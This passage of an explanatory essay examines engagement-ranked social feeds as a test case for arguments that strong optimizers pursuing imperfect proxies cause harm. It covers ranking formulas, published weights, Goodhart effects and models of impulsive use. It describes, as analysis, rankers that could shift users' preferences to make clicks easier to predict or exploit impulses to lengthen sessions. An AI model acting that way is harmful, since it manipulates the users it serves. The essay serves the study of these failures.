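# Engagement-Optimizing Recommender Systems as a Test Case for Arguments about Powerful Optimizers

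## What is an engagement-optimizing feed, and why is it cited in debates about AI risk?

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, by Vendrov and Nixon, defines a recommender system as software that helps people choose among a large number of items, usually by narrowing the options to a few. Its central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram. It treats search engines and shopping sites as less central because their users type in a query. A feed doesn't need a query. When someone opens the app, the software decides what goes at the top of the screen based on what it has recorded about that person and others with similar habits.

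An engagement-optimizing feed ranks posts mainly by predicted engagement, which means actions a platform can record, such as clicking, watching, liking, commenting and sharing. For each candidate post, the system estimates how likely the user is to take each action, computes a weighted sum of these estimates, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. Platforms also track retention, or whether users keep coming back, usually by daily active users or next-day return. The simple alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

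People who worry about advanced AI cite these feeds because billions of people already use them and they seem to be a real example of a powerful optimizer causing harm by pursuing an imperfect goal. People disagree about whether the feeds fit that description.

### From newest-first to predicted engagement

Recommender systems are older than social media. In 1979 Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked people questions, used their answers to sort them into "stereotypes", and suggested books to match. Experimental systems for filtering email and news followed in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Amazon began recommending products based on which items had customers in common.

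Social platforms first built their feeds from the people a user had chosen to follow. Twitter showed posts in time order until it tested ranking in 2015, and it released the ranked version worldwide a year later. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and by 2016 the company said it placed the stories it predicted users cared about at the top.

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favored clicks, which rewarded tempting titles whether or not the videos were any good. That year YouTube shifted the weight to watch time, explaining that people clicked on some videos and then abandoned them. The company had noticed a flaw in its measure, but it replaced it with another measure of engagement. TikTok, which launched internationally in 2018, went further than the other platforms in relying on prediction. Its For You feed depends almost entirely on prediction and hardly at all on whom the user follows.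 An internal document that *The New York Times* obtained in 2021 showed that TikTok ranked videos to increase retention and time spent.

### How many people the feeds reach

Social media had 5.81 billion users in October 2026, according to Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026). We Are Social, which publishes the series with Meltwater, counted 5.79 billion "user identities" in April, equal to 69.9 percent of the world's population, but warned that these may not be unique people. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* put the count at 5.66 billion in October 2025, up from 2.27 billion ten years earlier, though revisions to the source data inflate the growth somewhat.

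Figures for individual companies are more reliable. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp each have more than 3 billion users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta still has widest social media reach*). WhatsApp and Messenger mostly carry private messages, so Meta's total overstates the audience for its ranked feeds. YouTube has around 2.6 billion monthly users, according to the research firm WARC Media (cited in Advanced Television, 2026, *YouTube worth $40bn to advertisers but growth decelerating*).

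With so many users, a small loss per hour adds up to a very large total. Vendrov and Nixon started from company figures of about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion on YouTube in 2019, and estimated that people spend roughly 100 million years on the big recommenders annually. They then supposed that better recommenders would improve the experience of that time by 1 percent, which gives a loss of a million years of healthy life every year. The 1 percent is a guess that they call conservative, but no measurement supports it, and Vendrov reports very low confidence that the essay's numbers mean anything. The hours are reasonably well established, but evidence is still needed on how an hour of feed affects a person.

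### Four terms

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning. The results are useful because they usually rise and fall with learning, but a teacher who drills pupils on little besides past papers can raise scores without a matching gain in learning.

A *principal* is the party whose goals an agent or a system is supposed to serve. When an estate agent shows a couple around a house, the principal is the seller, who pays the commission. A feed has at least three candidates for principal: the company, the user and the public.

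A *specification failure* happens when a system does well on the objective it was given but badly on the goal that objective stood for. Suppose a call center manager wants customers helped quickly, and so pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. The staff finish more calls by keeping them short, as the pay scheme rewards, but customers ring back the next day with the same problem. This is a specification failure only because the manager wanted more than a high call count.

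An *open-world setting* is one where nobody can list in advance all the situations that will come up or all the effects an action may have. Babysitting is an example, because even if the parents leave a page of instructions, the babysitter will meet something it doesn't cover. Chess is a closed setting, since the rules fix every legal move and every way to win.

### The argument from strong optimization

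The argument in which feeds figure is a general one about AI. Its fullest statement is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in outline it has three steps:

1. It is conceivable, and in practice easy, to give a system a goal that differs from what its designers want.
2. A strong optimizer will find and exploit the places where the two differ.
3. So when a strong optimizer works on an imperfect goal in the open world, harm is what we should expect.

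Most of the difficulty lies between the second step and the third, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each video is worth V to the viewer and the platform gives it a score S = V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V and both follow bell curves of the same width. If the ranker picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 videos, the winner's score is on average about 4.6 standard deviations of V above the mean. Half of that excess is error, so the video's worth is about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.2 for the best video in the pool. The viewer does worse than with the best video but far better than with a random pick. A larger pool increases both the shortfall and the gain.

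Strongly optimizing an imperfect proxy produces disappointing results, but not necessarily harm. It causes harm when whatever inflates the score, such as a misleading title or a post that makes people furious, also lowers the value to the viewer by enough to outweigh everything the score gets right. Defenders of the argument think this is normal in the open world, because any written objective leaves most things out. For example, a score built on watch time has no term for sleep, so if a feed can gain many extra minutes at one in the morning, nothing in the score counts against taking them.

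Critics respond by pointing to powerful optimizers that have worked well. Chess programs search far beyond any human player and play good chess, and theorem provers explore enormous numbers of possible steps and return proofs. If strong optimization plus an imperfect goal reliably led to disaster, the critics say, we should have seen more disasters by now. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* instead questions the term "goal-directed". Economic pressure may favor systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but it is unclear that this is the same property as the drive for control that would make most possible goals dangerous. A feed ranker fits that doubt fairly well, since it sorts posts by a score and need not have any plan beyond that. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, supports more work on AI safety but argues in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel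 on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that the classic arguments have had too little scrutiny for the money and careers that people have staked on them.

The reply that points to successful optimizers is weaker for feeds than for chess or mathematics. The rules of chess define winning, and a proof checker can confirm every line of a proof, so the objective and the goal are nearly the same in both fields. Nobody can write down what a feed is for. A user may want news of friends, a laugh, an hour of not thinking about work, or to have stopped scrolling earlier, and may not know which. Vendrov and Nixon suggest targeting what users would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate. That is a reasonable target, but no platform can record it the way it records a click.

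A month of recommendations may also change a viewer's tastes, and the viewer's later clicks then go back into the system as data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that ranking systems can perform better by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. If the general argument about powerful optimizers holds for any system already in wide use, it should hold for feeds.

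Vendrov and Nixon also argued that work on feeds would help with the alignment of artificial general intelligence, which means getting a system as capable as a human across the board to pursue what people want. Both problems involve learning from imperfect human feedback and resisting manipulation, and because feeds have billions of users, researchers would quickly learn which ideas fail. They estimated that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 percent of the larger problem, but they were so uncertain that they could also imagine 0.1 percent or 90 percent.

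### A case often stated as settled

Much of the commentary does not examine whether the harm happened. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, states that "YouTube's recommender maximized engagement by promoting controversy and misinformation." It lists this alongside simulations of military drones and a stock market crash set off by trading algorithms, describes all of them as "perfect execution of programmed objectives", and identifies specification as the deeper issue. It describes no experiment or measurement of what YouTube recommended or how the recommendations affected anyone.

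That sentence about YouTube contains two claims, that the recommender promoted controversy and misinformation and that it did so because this maximized engagement. Either could be false. Calling this a specification problem adds a third claim, that YouTube wanted something other than what it got. Brookings also writes that the systems in its examples eliminated obstacles to their goals, including humans, which is hard to connect with a list of suggested videos.

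Vendrov and Nixon were at first about as confident. Their essay calls the big recommenders extremely addictive and links them to damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note conceding that the evidence linking recommenders to concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but maintaining that their main argument did not depend much on it. The Brookings commentary, published four years later, includes no such caution about YouTube.

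### Three readings

The evidence has to decide between three accounts of what went on.

One account is *specification failure*: the company wanted to give people something they would value and used engagement as a proxy, but the optimizer increased engagement in ways that didn't provide that value. If this is right, the company is also harmed, since dissatisfied users eventually leave, and a better objective should help both the company and its users. Of the three accounts, this one most directly supports the argument about AI.

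Another is a *conflict of interest* between company and users, in which the ranker does what its owner wants and the users want something else. The companies' revenues make this somewhat plausible. Veiga reported that Meta's revenue for July to September 2026 was $64.60 billion, up 26 percent on the year before, and Advanced Television put YouTube's advertising revenue for 2025 at $40.4 billion. An objective that brings in this much money has not obviously failed the people who chose it. Vendrov and Nixon asked why the market had not already produced aligned recommenders. They considered that such systems might not be worth much money, might be very hard to build, or might be a public good in which no single firm will invest enough, and they settled on a mixture of the last two. The first explanation, which they set aside, would most plainly make this a conflict of interest. The remedy would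 then lie mainly in changing companies' incentives, and better ways of writing objectives would do little by themselves.

The remaining possibility is *overstated harm*. People may get roughly what they want from feeds, or the problems may come mostly from users' own choices, the people who make the posts, or politics outside the app. Legal and political alarm does not rule this out. In August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health, but that subject is much wider than ranking, and the size of a settlement is a poor guide to how much distress the order of posts caused.

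Experiments that replace a ranked feed with a chronological one can show how much harm ranking does, and surveys can show whether users think their time was well spent. Neither can show whether the harm comes from a specification failure or a conflict of interest. To distinguish the two, it helps to know how changing the objective affected a company's own results, and whether the company kept the change once the downsides were clear. The answer may well differ between harms such as late-night scrolling and political hostility.

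## How does a feed ranker work, and how hard does it optimize?

A feed has to pick a few dozen posts out of millions moments after someone opens the app. Examining every post closely would take too long, so platforms first discard nearly all of them using methods that need little computation, then run more computationally demanding models on the rest.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about this process than its rivals. It released part of its ranking code in 2023 and, on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), a new system built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. In the notes to its May release, X explained which user actions counted but not how much each one counted. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added the working weights on August 13. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*,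 updated in June 2026, describes the system for Facebook's short videos in plain language but includes no weights.

### Gathering candidates

X (2026) describes two main sources of posts. Software called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. A separate search uses a *two-tower* model to find posts by everyone else. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes this model as the standard design today.

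One tower is a neural network that turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the first number stood for comedy and the second for horror. A user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 with a funny video at (0.8, 0.2), but only 0.18 with a horror clip at (0.1, 0.9). Real systems use far more numbers (256 in the small model that X released for outsiders to run), and training doesn't give them labels like "comedy". The search is fast because the platform can compute every post's numbers in advance.

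X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the candidate pool at a few thousand posts. On Facebook Reels, a lightweight model picks roughly 10 to 100 videos for the full models to score.

### Predicting each action

For each remaining post, the main model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X listed 15 in May. Eleven are forms of engagement, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author, or pausing on the post, which engineers call *dwell*. The other four are signs of displeasure: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. In later versions, the blogger found about sixty predictions in August, and the commentator Peter Mick, in *X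 AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counted 31 scores in December. They may not have been counting the same thing.

Meta names ten significant predictions for Reels. One is the chance that the user will like the reel, and two are the chances that they will hide it or ask to see fewer like it. The other seven concern opening and watching, including whether the user will keep watching reels after opening one in full screen and whether they will move on to the next reel after finishing this one. These last two have as much to do with the length of the session as with the reel.

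Engineers train such models by *supervised learning*. The platform's logs record whether each user who saw a post commented on it. The model predicts each outcome, and training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. If the model is good, posts with a predicted comment rate of 3 percent get comments about 3 percent of the time.

Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, that the most important predictors are often simple measures of how much the user has engaged with similar posts and how much other users have engaged with this one. The logs are also incomplete, because users can react only to what an earlier version of the ranker showed them. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. A missing click may mean that the user wasn't interested or that they were never shown the post.

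X's model scores each post without information about the other candidates. This keeps scores consistent and lets X reuse them if someone refreshes the feed within three minutes. It also means that the model doesn't plan a reading session or place one post to set up the next.

### Combining the predictions

The *value formula* turns the predictions into one number:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

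This example uses two hypothetical posts and illustrative weights. Post A is a friend's holiday photo, which people like and scroll past, and post B is a complaint about parking, which people reply to.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 15 | 30 | |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 + 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.79 |

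Post B ranks first. If every weight were 1, post A would win by 0.115 to 0.08 with the same predictions. If a share always counts twice as much as a comment, post B wins whenever a comment is worth more than two likes. The model can't determine what a comment is worth, so someone at the company has to choose.

In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20, which accounts for the "40 times" in Antipov's headline. A report had a weight of −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, and that the formula doesn't count reports other people have already made. People who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes were therefore wrong. Even a small predicted chance matters, though. On X's ratio, with a like counted as 1, a one-in-a-thousand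 chance of a report would take 0.468 off post B and drop it below post A.

The weights are a poor guide to what X values, because they also compensate for how rare each action is. A small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large quantity. X gave each second of predicted dwell time a weight of 0.004, so ten seconds add 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8 percent chance of a like.

Dwell seems to be a newer part of the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* found no sign of it in the 2023 version and considered its absence a good thing, because people can't help staring at things they would never share. Twitter gave replies heavy weight instead. The first weights it published made a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered worth 75, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's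 Open Source Algorithm*. A revised list, in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, cut the reply to 13.5. Relative to a like, the weight on a reply fell from 54 to 27 in 2023 and was 10 in August 2026. The formula can also include a prediction of how the user would answer a survey about the post, though X's May list has no such term.

### Rules for quality, safety and variety

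X wrote in May that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That may be a fair account of how the model makes its predictions, but people still set many of the rules that X applies afterwards. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes five adjustments to the weighted sum in the August code:

- If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X squeezes the post's score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
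- One little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around slot 15 or 16, to give it a chance of finding readers.
- Further posts by the same author count for less. The second keeps 62.5 percent of its score, the third 43.75 percent, and so on down to a minimum of 25 percent.
- X multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same discount.
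- A final step trades score against variety, so that near-identical posts don't fill the screen.

These rules can reverse the order the formula produced. Suppose post B is a stranger's second post in the pool. The repetition rule lowers its score from 0.79 to 0.49, and the rule for posts from outside the user's network lowers it again to 0.37. Post B now ranks below post A, which comes from a friend and scores 0.40.

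Safety checks come last. X shows only 35 posts but selects 50, because it expects the checks to remove some. It applies 26 of the checks only to posts from authors the user doesn't follow. A spam filter that catches nearly all spam will also catch some legitimate posts, and X accepts that error more readily when the user hasn't chosen to follow the author.

In December, Mick found a newer rule for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks. X labels such posts and says it then ignores their predicted replies when ranking them. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. The rule makes sense as a patch, because once replies increase a post's reach, some people write posts only to get replies.

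### Who or what is optimizing?

Describing a feed as "an optimizer" runs together three processes that work at different speeds:

- *Training* fits the model's predictions to recorded behavior.
- *Tuning* is the work of staff, who change weights and rules and keep the changes that do well in tests.
- *Company strategy* determines which results count as doing well, chiefly retention and revenue.

The platform optimizes for engagement when it sorts posts by the value formula, not when it trains the model. In training, the model does just as well by correctly predicting that nobody will comment as by correctly predicting that everyone will.

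Platforms tune their rankers with A/B tests, in which they show different versions of the feed to two random groups of users and compare what the users do. Cunningham quotes YouTube engineers who wrote in 2016 that they were constantly tuning their ranking objective this way, and Netflix engineers who judged new algorithms by viewing time and cancellations. In July 2026, X adjusted its code to favor posts from people who follow each other, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. In the August code, the boost raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20, so a mutual follower's post gains a lot only if the model predicts that the user will reply.

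Mick also tracked the weight on "not interested", which went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10 percent, which looks more like people adjusting the weight by hand and checking the results than a computer solving for the best value. The code doesn't record how X made these decisions.

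Engagement and retention usually rise together, so it is harder to see from outside which one the company would choose. Cunningham argues that platforms care about engagement mainly as a means to retention. Leaders would give up a good deal of engagement for more daily users, and would even accept fewer daily users for a while if they were confident of having more later. Individual teams often have engagement targets, but mainly because engagement is easier to measure.

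When YouTube switched its ranking from clicks to watch time in 2012, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, and YouTube kept the change. Facebook likewise demotes posts that beg for likes and headlines that withhold or exaggerate information. Such posts get plenty of engagement, but Cunningham writes that in most cases experiments confirmed that demoting them increased long-run retention.

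Cunningham also sets out the mathematics. Let *r* be how much seeing a post contributes to a user's retention, *e* its predicted engagement and *q* its quality, all on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. If the three follow a joint bell curve, the best estimate of *r* is

E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q)e + (ρ_q − γρₑ)q] / (1 − γ²)

where ρₑ is the covariance of engagement with retention, ρ_q that of quality with retention, and γ that of engagement with quality. Put in some invented values: ρₑ = 0.3, ρ_q = 0.2 and γ = −0.2, so that engaging posts tend to be slightly worse. The estimate is then about 0.35e + 0.27q. A company with these numbers that cared about nothing except retention should still give quality about three-quarters as much weight as engagement. The difficulty is that nobody can observe *r* directly for a single post. Companies have to infer it from experiments.

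Retention can't be the only goal, however. Cunningham's main outside evidence for it is that most listed platforms report their number of active users every quarter, whereas he knows of none that reports total engagement. But Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post about its results, reports the gains from better ranking in views and time spent. More time means more room for ads, so an extra half hour can earn Meta money even from someone who would have come back tomorrow anyway. Companies also give up some retention on purpose. Cunningham estimates that platforms often spend around 5 percent of their budget on moderating content, although sensitive material typically affects retention by only about 0.1 percent or less. He attributes this partly to a sense of moral duty and partly to pressure from advertisers, regulators, the press and others.

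### Predicting the next action or planning for next month

A model trained to predict reactions to one post has a short horizon. *Reinforcement learning* works differently: the system takes actions, receives rewards, and learns a policy that makes the total reward as large as possible. For a feed, the total might be

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is today's reward, r₁ is tomorrow's, and δ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

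Suppose one video would hold a viewer for three minutes, and another would hold them for one minute but raise the chance of a 40-minute visit tomorrow by 10 percentage points. A ranker that sorts videos by expected watch time picks the first, while a system that values tomorrow's watch time almost as much as today's picks the second, because 1 + 0.1 × 40 is 5 minutes. That could be good for viewers if they return because they enjoyed the video, but such a system might also increase watch time by changing what they want.

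Optimizing over long horizons is difficult in practice. If someone sees 200 posts today and comes back tomorrow, the platform has only that one return, observed a day later, to judge 200 ranking decisions. De Pasquale and colleagues identify sparse data and delayed feedback as the obstacles to optimizing for retention. They describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as promising but largely experimental and not widely used in production.

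Some platforms have reported using reinforcement learning. In 2019, Google researchers described live experiments on YouTube with a recommender trained this way. In 2023, Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, reported launching a system that used reinforcement learning to bring users back sooner. X's notes describe a model that predicts users' actions, and Meta's description of Reels also lists predictions. Neither mentions reinforcement learning, but the companies may still use it.

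A company can optimize for the long term without a long-horizon model. If staff run a test for three months and keep the weights that brought more people back, the organization has optimized for retention, even though the model predicts nothing beyond the next click. This is slow and crude compared with reinforcement learning, because staff can try only so many versions and each version has to suit millions of people at once. But it can find the same sort of strategy, even if the people involved don't understand why it works.

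### Larger models

The newest recommenders borrow heavily from language models. Older systems relied on engineers to choose useful facts about a user, such as how many sports videos they had watched that week. X adapted its Phoenix model from the open-source language model Grok-1. Phoenix instead takes in the sequence of posts the user has liked, replied to and shared, somewhat as a chatbot takes in the words of a conversation. Order can then matter, because three cooking videos after a month of football may mean something different from the same three scattered through the month.

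Meta has taken the same approach with advertising. In late 2025 it doubled the number of processors used to train its Generative Ads Recommendation Model and adopted a design that can use longer histories of people's behavior, including more of what they do with ordinary posts on Instagram. Meta credits these changes with 3.5 percent more ad clicks on Facebook and over 1 percent more conversions, such as purchases, on Instagram. The figures concern ads, not the order of posts, but they show how Meta can earn money from a record of someone's scrolling both by using it to choose the next video and by using it to choose the ad beside it.

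"Generative" can also mean a bigger change to the pipeline. In 2025 Kuaishou described OneRec, which replaces the separate stages for finding and ranking candidates with a single model. The model generates the identifiers of the videos to show next, much as a language model generates words. X's system still gathers candidates, scores them and adds up the results with explicit weights, so people outside the company can at least see how much a reply counts. With a single generative model, how much a reply counts might depend on the training data or the reward, where it would be harder to find.

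### How strong is the optimization?

One measure of how hard a ranker optimizes is the fraction of posts it selects. Showing 35 posts from a pool of a few thousand means taking roughly the top 1 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, the average post in that group scores about 2.7 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and the pool was already selected from a far larger number of posts. But the scores are predictions of engagement, and errors in them reduce the real gain, as they did in the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 videos.

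A better measure is how much the ranking changes what people do. Cunningham writes that users with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9 percent more daily activity over the long run than users with chronological feeds, and spend 10–99 percent more time. These ranges just mean "single-digit" and "double-digit", so the 99 percent shouldn't be taken as an experimental result.

The experiments that Cunningham lists support the lower part of the range for time. In 2020, as part of a study of the US election, Meta gave some users chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram, so ranking increased time by about 25 percent and 11 percent compared with chronological feeds. A 2018 Facebook test found a drop of only 3 percent after ten days, but the effect was still growing and the feed kept some of its ranking rules.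 Neither experiment reported daily users, so the only support for the 1–9 percent figure is Cunningham's own statement.

If Cunningham is right, ranking does much more to keep people on the app once they have opened it than to bring them back. On a service with 3 billion daily users, though, even 1 percent is 30 million people. Cunningham adds that the true effect is larger than the tests measure, because users who post and reply more make the app more attractive to everyone else, including people in the comparison group.

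The platforms are also still finding improvements. Meta says that ranking changes in the last quarter of 2025 increased views of ordinary feed and video posts on Facebook by 7 percent, and that changes to Threads, its text-based rival to X, increased time spent there by 20 percent. Meta published these figures in a post meant to impress investors and advertisers, and didn't explain how it measured them. Still, Facebook has been ranking its feed for well over a decade, and a gain of 7 percent in one quarter suggests that it wasn't close to the limit of what better ranking could achieve.

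Feeds are therefore strong optimizers in some respects and weak ones in others. They make an enormous number of choices, using detailed records of each user and constant feedback. But a ranker like X's evaluates one post at a time, looks only a short way ahead, and can choose only from what people have already posted, so it can't invent a more gripping post. A chess program, by contrast, searches through sequences of moves that nobody has ever played.

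The ranking gives creators a reason to change what they post. De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators shift toward formats and topics they know will get high engagement, which changes the pool of posts for everyone. Now that X publishes its weights, creators can work from the actual numbers. Mick's thread ends with a long list of what the algorithm rewards, including a direct message (5 points) and a new follower (4).

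## Does maximizing engagement give users what they value?

People react to posts for different reasons. Someone might comment on a friend's wedding photo because it made them happy, and on a stranger's post because it was so insulting that they felt they had to reply. A value formula with one weight for comments counts both equally. Whether ranking by engagement serves users well or badly therefore depends on how common each kind of comment is.

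### Value and temptation

Let the engagement a post gets, E, be the sum of two parts:

E = V + T

V is what the post is worth to the user on reflection. T, for temptation, is everything else that makes people react, such as a misleading title or an insult. (In the earlier example of picking from 1,000 videos, E stood for error. Here it stands for engagement.) When a ranker swaps one post for another with one more unit of engagement, the expected gain in value is

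Cov(V, E) / Var(E)

The covariance in the numerator measures how much value and engagement rise and fall together, and the variance in the denominator measures how much engagement varies from post to post.

If V and T are unrelated and vary equally, as value and error did in the video example, the ratio is 0.5 and a more selective ranker serves the user better. If T instead has twice V's standard deviation and a correlation of −0.6 with it, more tempting posts tend to be worth less. With V's standard deviation set to 1, the covariance is 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 and the variance is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The ratio is then about −0.08, so each extra unit of engagement slightly reduces the value the user gets.

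The table shows how much more or less valuable a ranker's pick is, on average, than a random post. Differences are in standard deviations of V, and all variables are assumed to be normally distributed.

| Ranker picks the most engaging of | V and T unrelated, equal spread | T twice as spread out, correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 posts | +1.09 | −0.19 |
| 1,000 posts | +2.29 | −0.40 |
| 1,000,000 posts | +3.44 | −0.60 |

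In the bad case, selecting more strongly for engagement makes users worse off, but slowly. Most of their loss comes from missing better posts the ranker could have shown them, since the best of 1,000 posts would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in value to the user.

Harder selection hurts users whenever the covariance of V and E is negative, which happens when

correlation of V and T < −(standard deviation of V) / (standard deviation of T)

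Temptation therefore has to vary more than value does, and the negative correlation between them has to be strong enough. If temptation varies twice as much as value, the correlation must be below −0.5, and if it varies three times as much, below about −0.33.

The model treats each post's value as a single number and assumes that the ranker doesn't change the pool of posts. It also assumes that the same straight line relates value to engagement across all posts, including the extreme ones a ranker picks. This holds if value and engagement jointly follow a bell curve, but on real platforms a few posts get vastly more engagement than the rest. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of maximizing a measure depends heavily on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are common enough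 (a *heavy tail*), pushing the measure far enough can be useless for the goal or even harmful to it.

For example, suppose one video in a thousand has a title so outrageous that people click on it regardless of its quality. A ranker that shows the top tenth of the pool still selects mostly for quality, but one that shows only the top thousandth selects the outrageous titles, and the viewer gets videos no better than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the effect of selection also depends on how the gap and the goal are related. In one of its examples, large gaps occur with low values of the goal, so harder selection does damage whatever the exact shape of the heavy tail.

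### Why poor posts can win

More tempting posts can be less valuable when people have to react before they can tell how good a post is. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by looks alone, which would leave shoppers with attractive but bland apples. The problem is small for jokes and photos, which people can judge immediately, and larger for factual claims, because readers can't tell whether a headline is true just by reading it.

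Publishers can widen the gap between what users click and what they value. A dishonest publisher can choose more clickable headlines than an honest one because its headlines don't have to be true. The most clickable headlines will therefore be false more often than the average headline. Readers learn to distrust exciting claims, but they keep clicking because some of those claims are true.

Cunningham lists several signs of this at Facebook. BuzzFeed reported that half of the most-seen posts about the US election in the summer of 2016 were misinformation. In a 2019 analysis that was later leaked, an employee found that posts scoring low on the company's own quality measure had significantly higher predicted engagement.

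Cunningham points out in a footnote that the leaked analysis is less conclusive than it looks. Suppose quality and engagement are unrelated across all posts, but the ranker penalizes low quality. Low-quality posts then reach users only if they are unusually engaging, so among the posts people see, the low-quality ones are more engaging on average. It is unclear whether the analysis covered all available posts or only those people saw. The quality score also reflected Facebook's judgment, which users may not have shared.

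### A user with two minds

A session can go wrong even if the user was glad to see most of the posts in it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling would probably be right if the bowl held salad, but a host who looks only at how much people eat can't distinguish the two cases.

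Their model splits the user into a "system 2" that thinks ahead and a "system 1" that reaches for the next item on impulse. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *p*, which they call moreishness, is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

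Once system 2 has had enough, the user keeps going until an item fails to hook system 1. The wanted part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and the unwanted part p/(1 − p), which gives

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all. Here are some illustrative values with v = 2 and W = 1:

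| Feed | q | p | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two feeds both double session length, but one also doubles the user's benefit, while the other reduces it to zero. They would score the same in an A/B test that measured session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that gives the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. If the content were slightly more moreish, the user would quit. Someone who deletes an app after months of heavy use may have reached that point.

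Measuring retention would help to a limited extent. A user in this model keeps opening the app as long as a visit is worth anything, so a return visit shows that the benefit is positive but not how large it is. But real users differ in their limits, and if the most easily hooked began to leave, the platform would have some warning.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because if the content that hooks people is also content they enjoy more, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly ideal for users when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. But engagement can be a poor measure of value even when users don't act impulsively. For example, a long series of instructional videos holds people for longer than one short video that answers the question.

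The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy. It still fails because it takes what people do as a record of what they want. A charity that wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank posts by the user's past activity would make the same mistake. The model therefore shows that specification failure is possible without any conflict of interest. It can't show that people use real feeds more from impulse than because they value them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out. If satisfaction rises with session length and then starts to fall, for instance, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

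### What the formula leaves out

An objective can also go wrong because it leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a principal who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them.

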